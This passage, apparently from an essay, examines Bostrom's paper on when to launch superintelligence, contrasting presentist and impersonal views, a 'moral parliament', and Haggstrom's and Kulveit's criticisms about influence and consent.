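| The same risk, with the wish | Year 217 | Year 98 |

The wish brings the two dates closer when research is fast, but when research is slow it widens the gap from 15 years to 119 and reverses its direction. In the slow case, the founders prefer a launch so late that they will all be dead. They have nothing of their own to lose by waiting longer, so they choose the same date as the impersonal view. Each later population includes people who would die during the wait, and by year 98 those alive are willing to accept the remaining 30% risk. The founders would therefore want to prevent their successors from lifting the ban too soon.

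Taking people's wishes into account therefore makes presentism more humane, but not reliably more consistent. Once the founders have died, a strict presentist also has to ignore their wishes, however much they cared about what happened afterwards.

### One voice among several

Bostrom defends studying the standpoint of his paper without arguing that it is correct. He says it may be part of a more plausible view, or one group in a "moral parliament", an imaginary assembly in which moral theories have seats in proportion to how likely they are to be true.

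Whether such an assembly would be consistent depends on how the seats are divided. Suppose it decides by majority vote, and the only other members represent the impersonal view and always prefer the safer launch in 2110. If presentists have 60% of the seats, the assembly chooses 2060 when it votes in 2030, then switches to 2110 when it votes again in 2060. If they have 40%, it chooses 2110 both times. If members could bargain, the presentists might make concessions on other issues in 2030 in return for a launch in 2060, but by 2060 they would no longer want that launch.

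Haggstrom, in *Full speed ahead!*, rejects the defence that Bostrom is only exploring one perspective. He calls Bostrom's statement of the paper's limits "a kind of deniability clause", because it would let Bostrom disown any reckless conclusion people draw. He also holds Bostrom responsible for publishing this analysis first and leaving the impersonal one for a future that might never come. Kulveit similarly expects people to cite the paper in support of acceleration, and Bostrom concedes that this is plausible. These are reasonable worries about the paper's influence, but they do not show that its moral standpoint is mistaken.

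Haggstrom's other main complaint is that the paper never mentions consent. He thinks at least a solid majority of the world's population should agree before developers build superintelligence. He says that requiring everyone's agreement would amount to a complete prohibition.

A majority vote can remove a reversal that presentism produces. In the choice between 2060 and 2110, if everyone voted in their own interest, five billion people would vote for the launch the founders planned and three billion would vote against it. But the majority would be imposing a 70% risk of death on the minority, and nobody born later would have had a vote.
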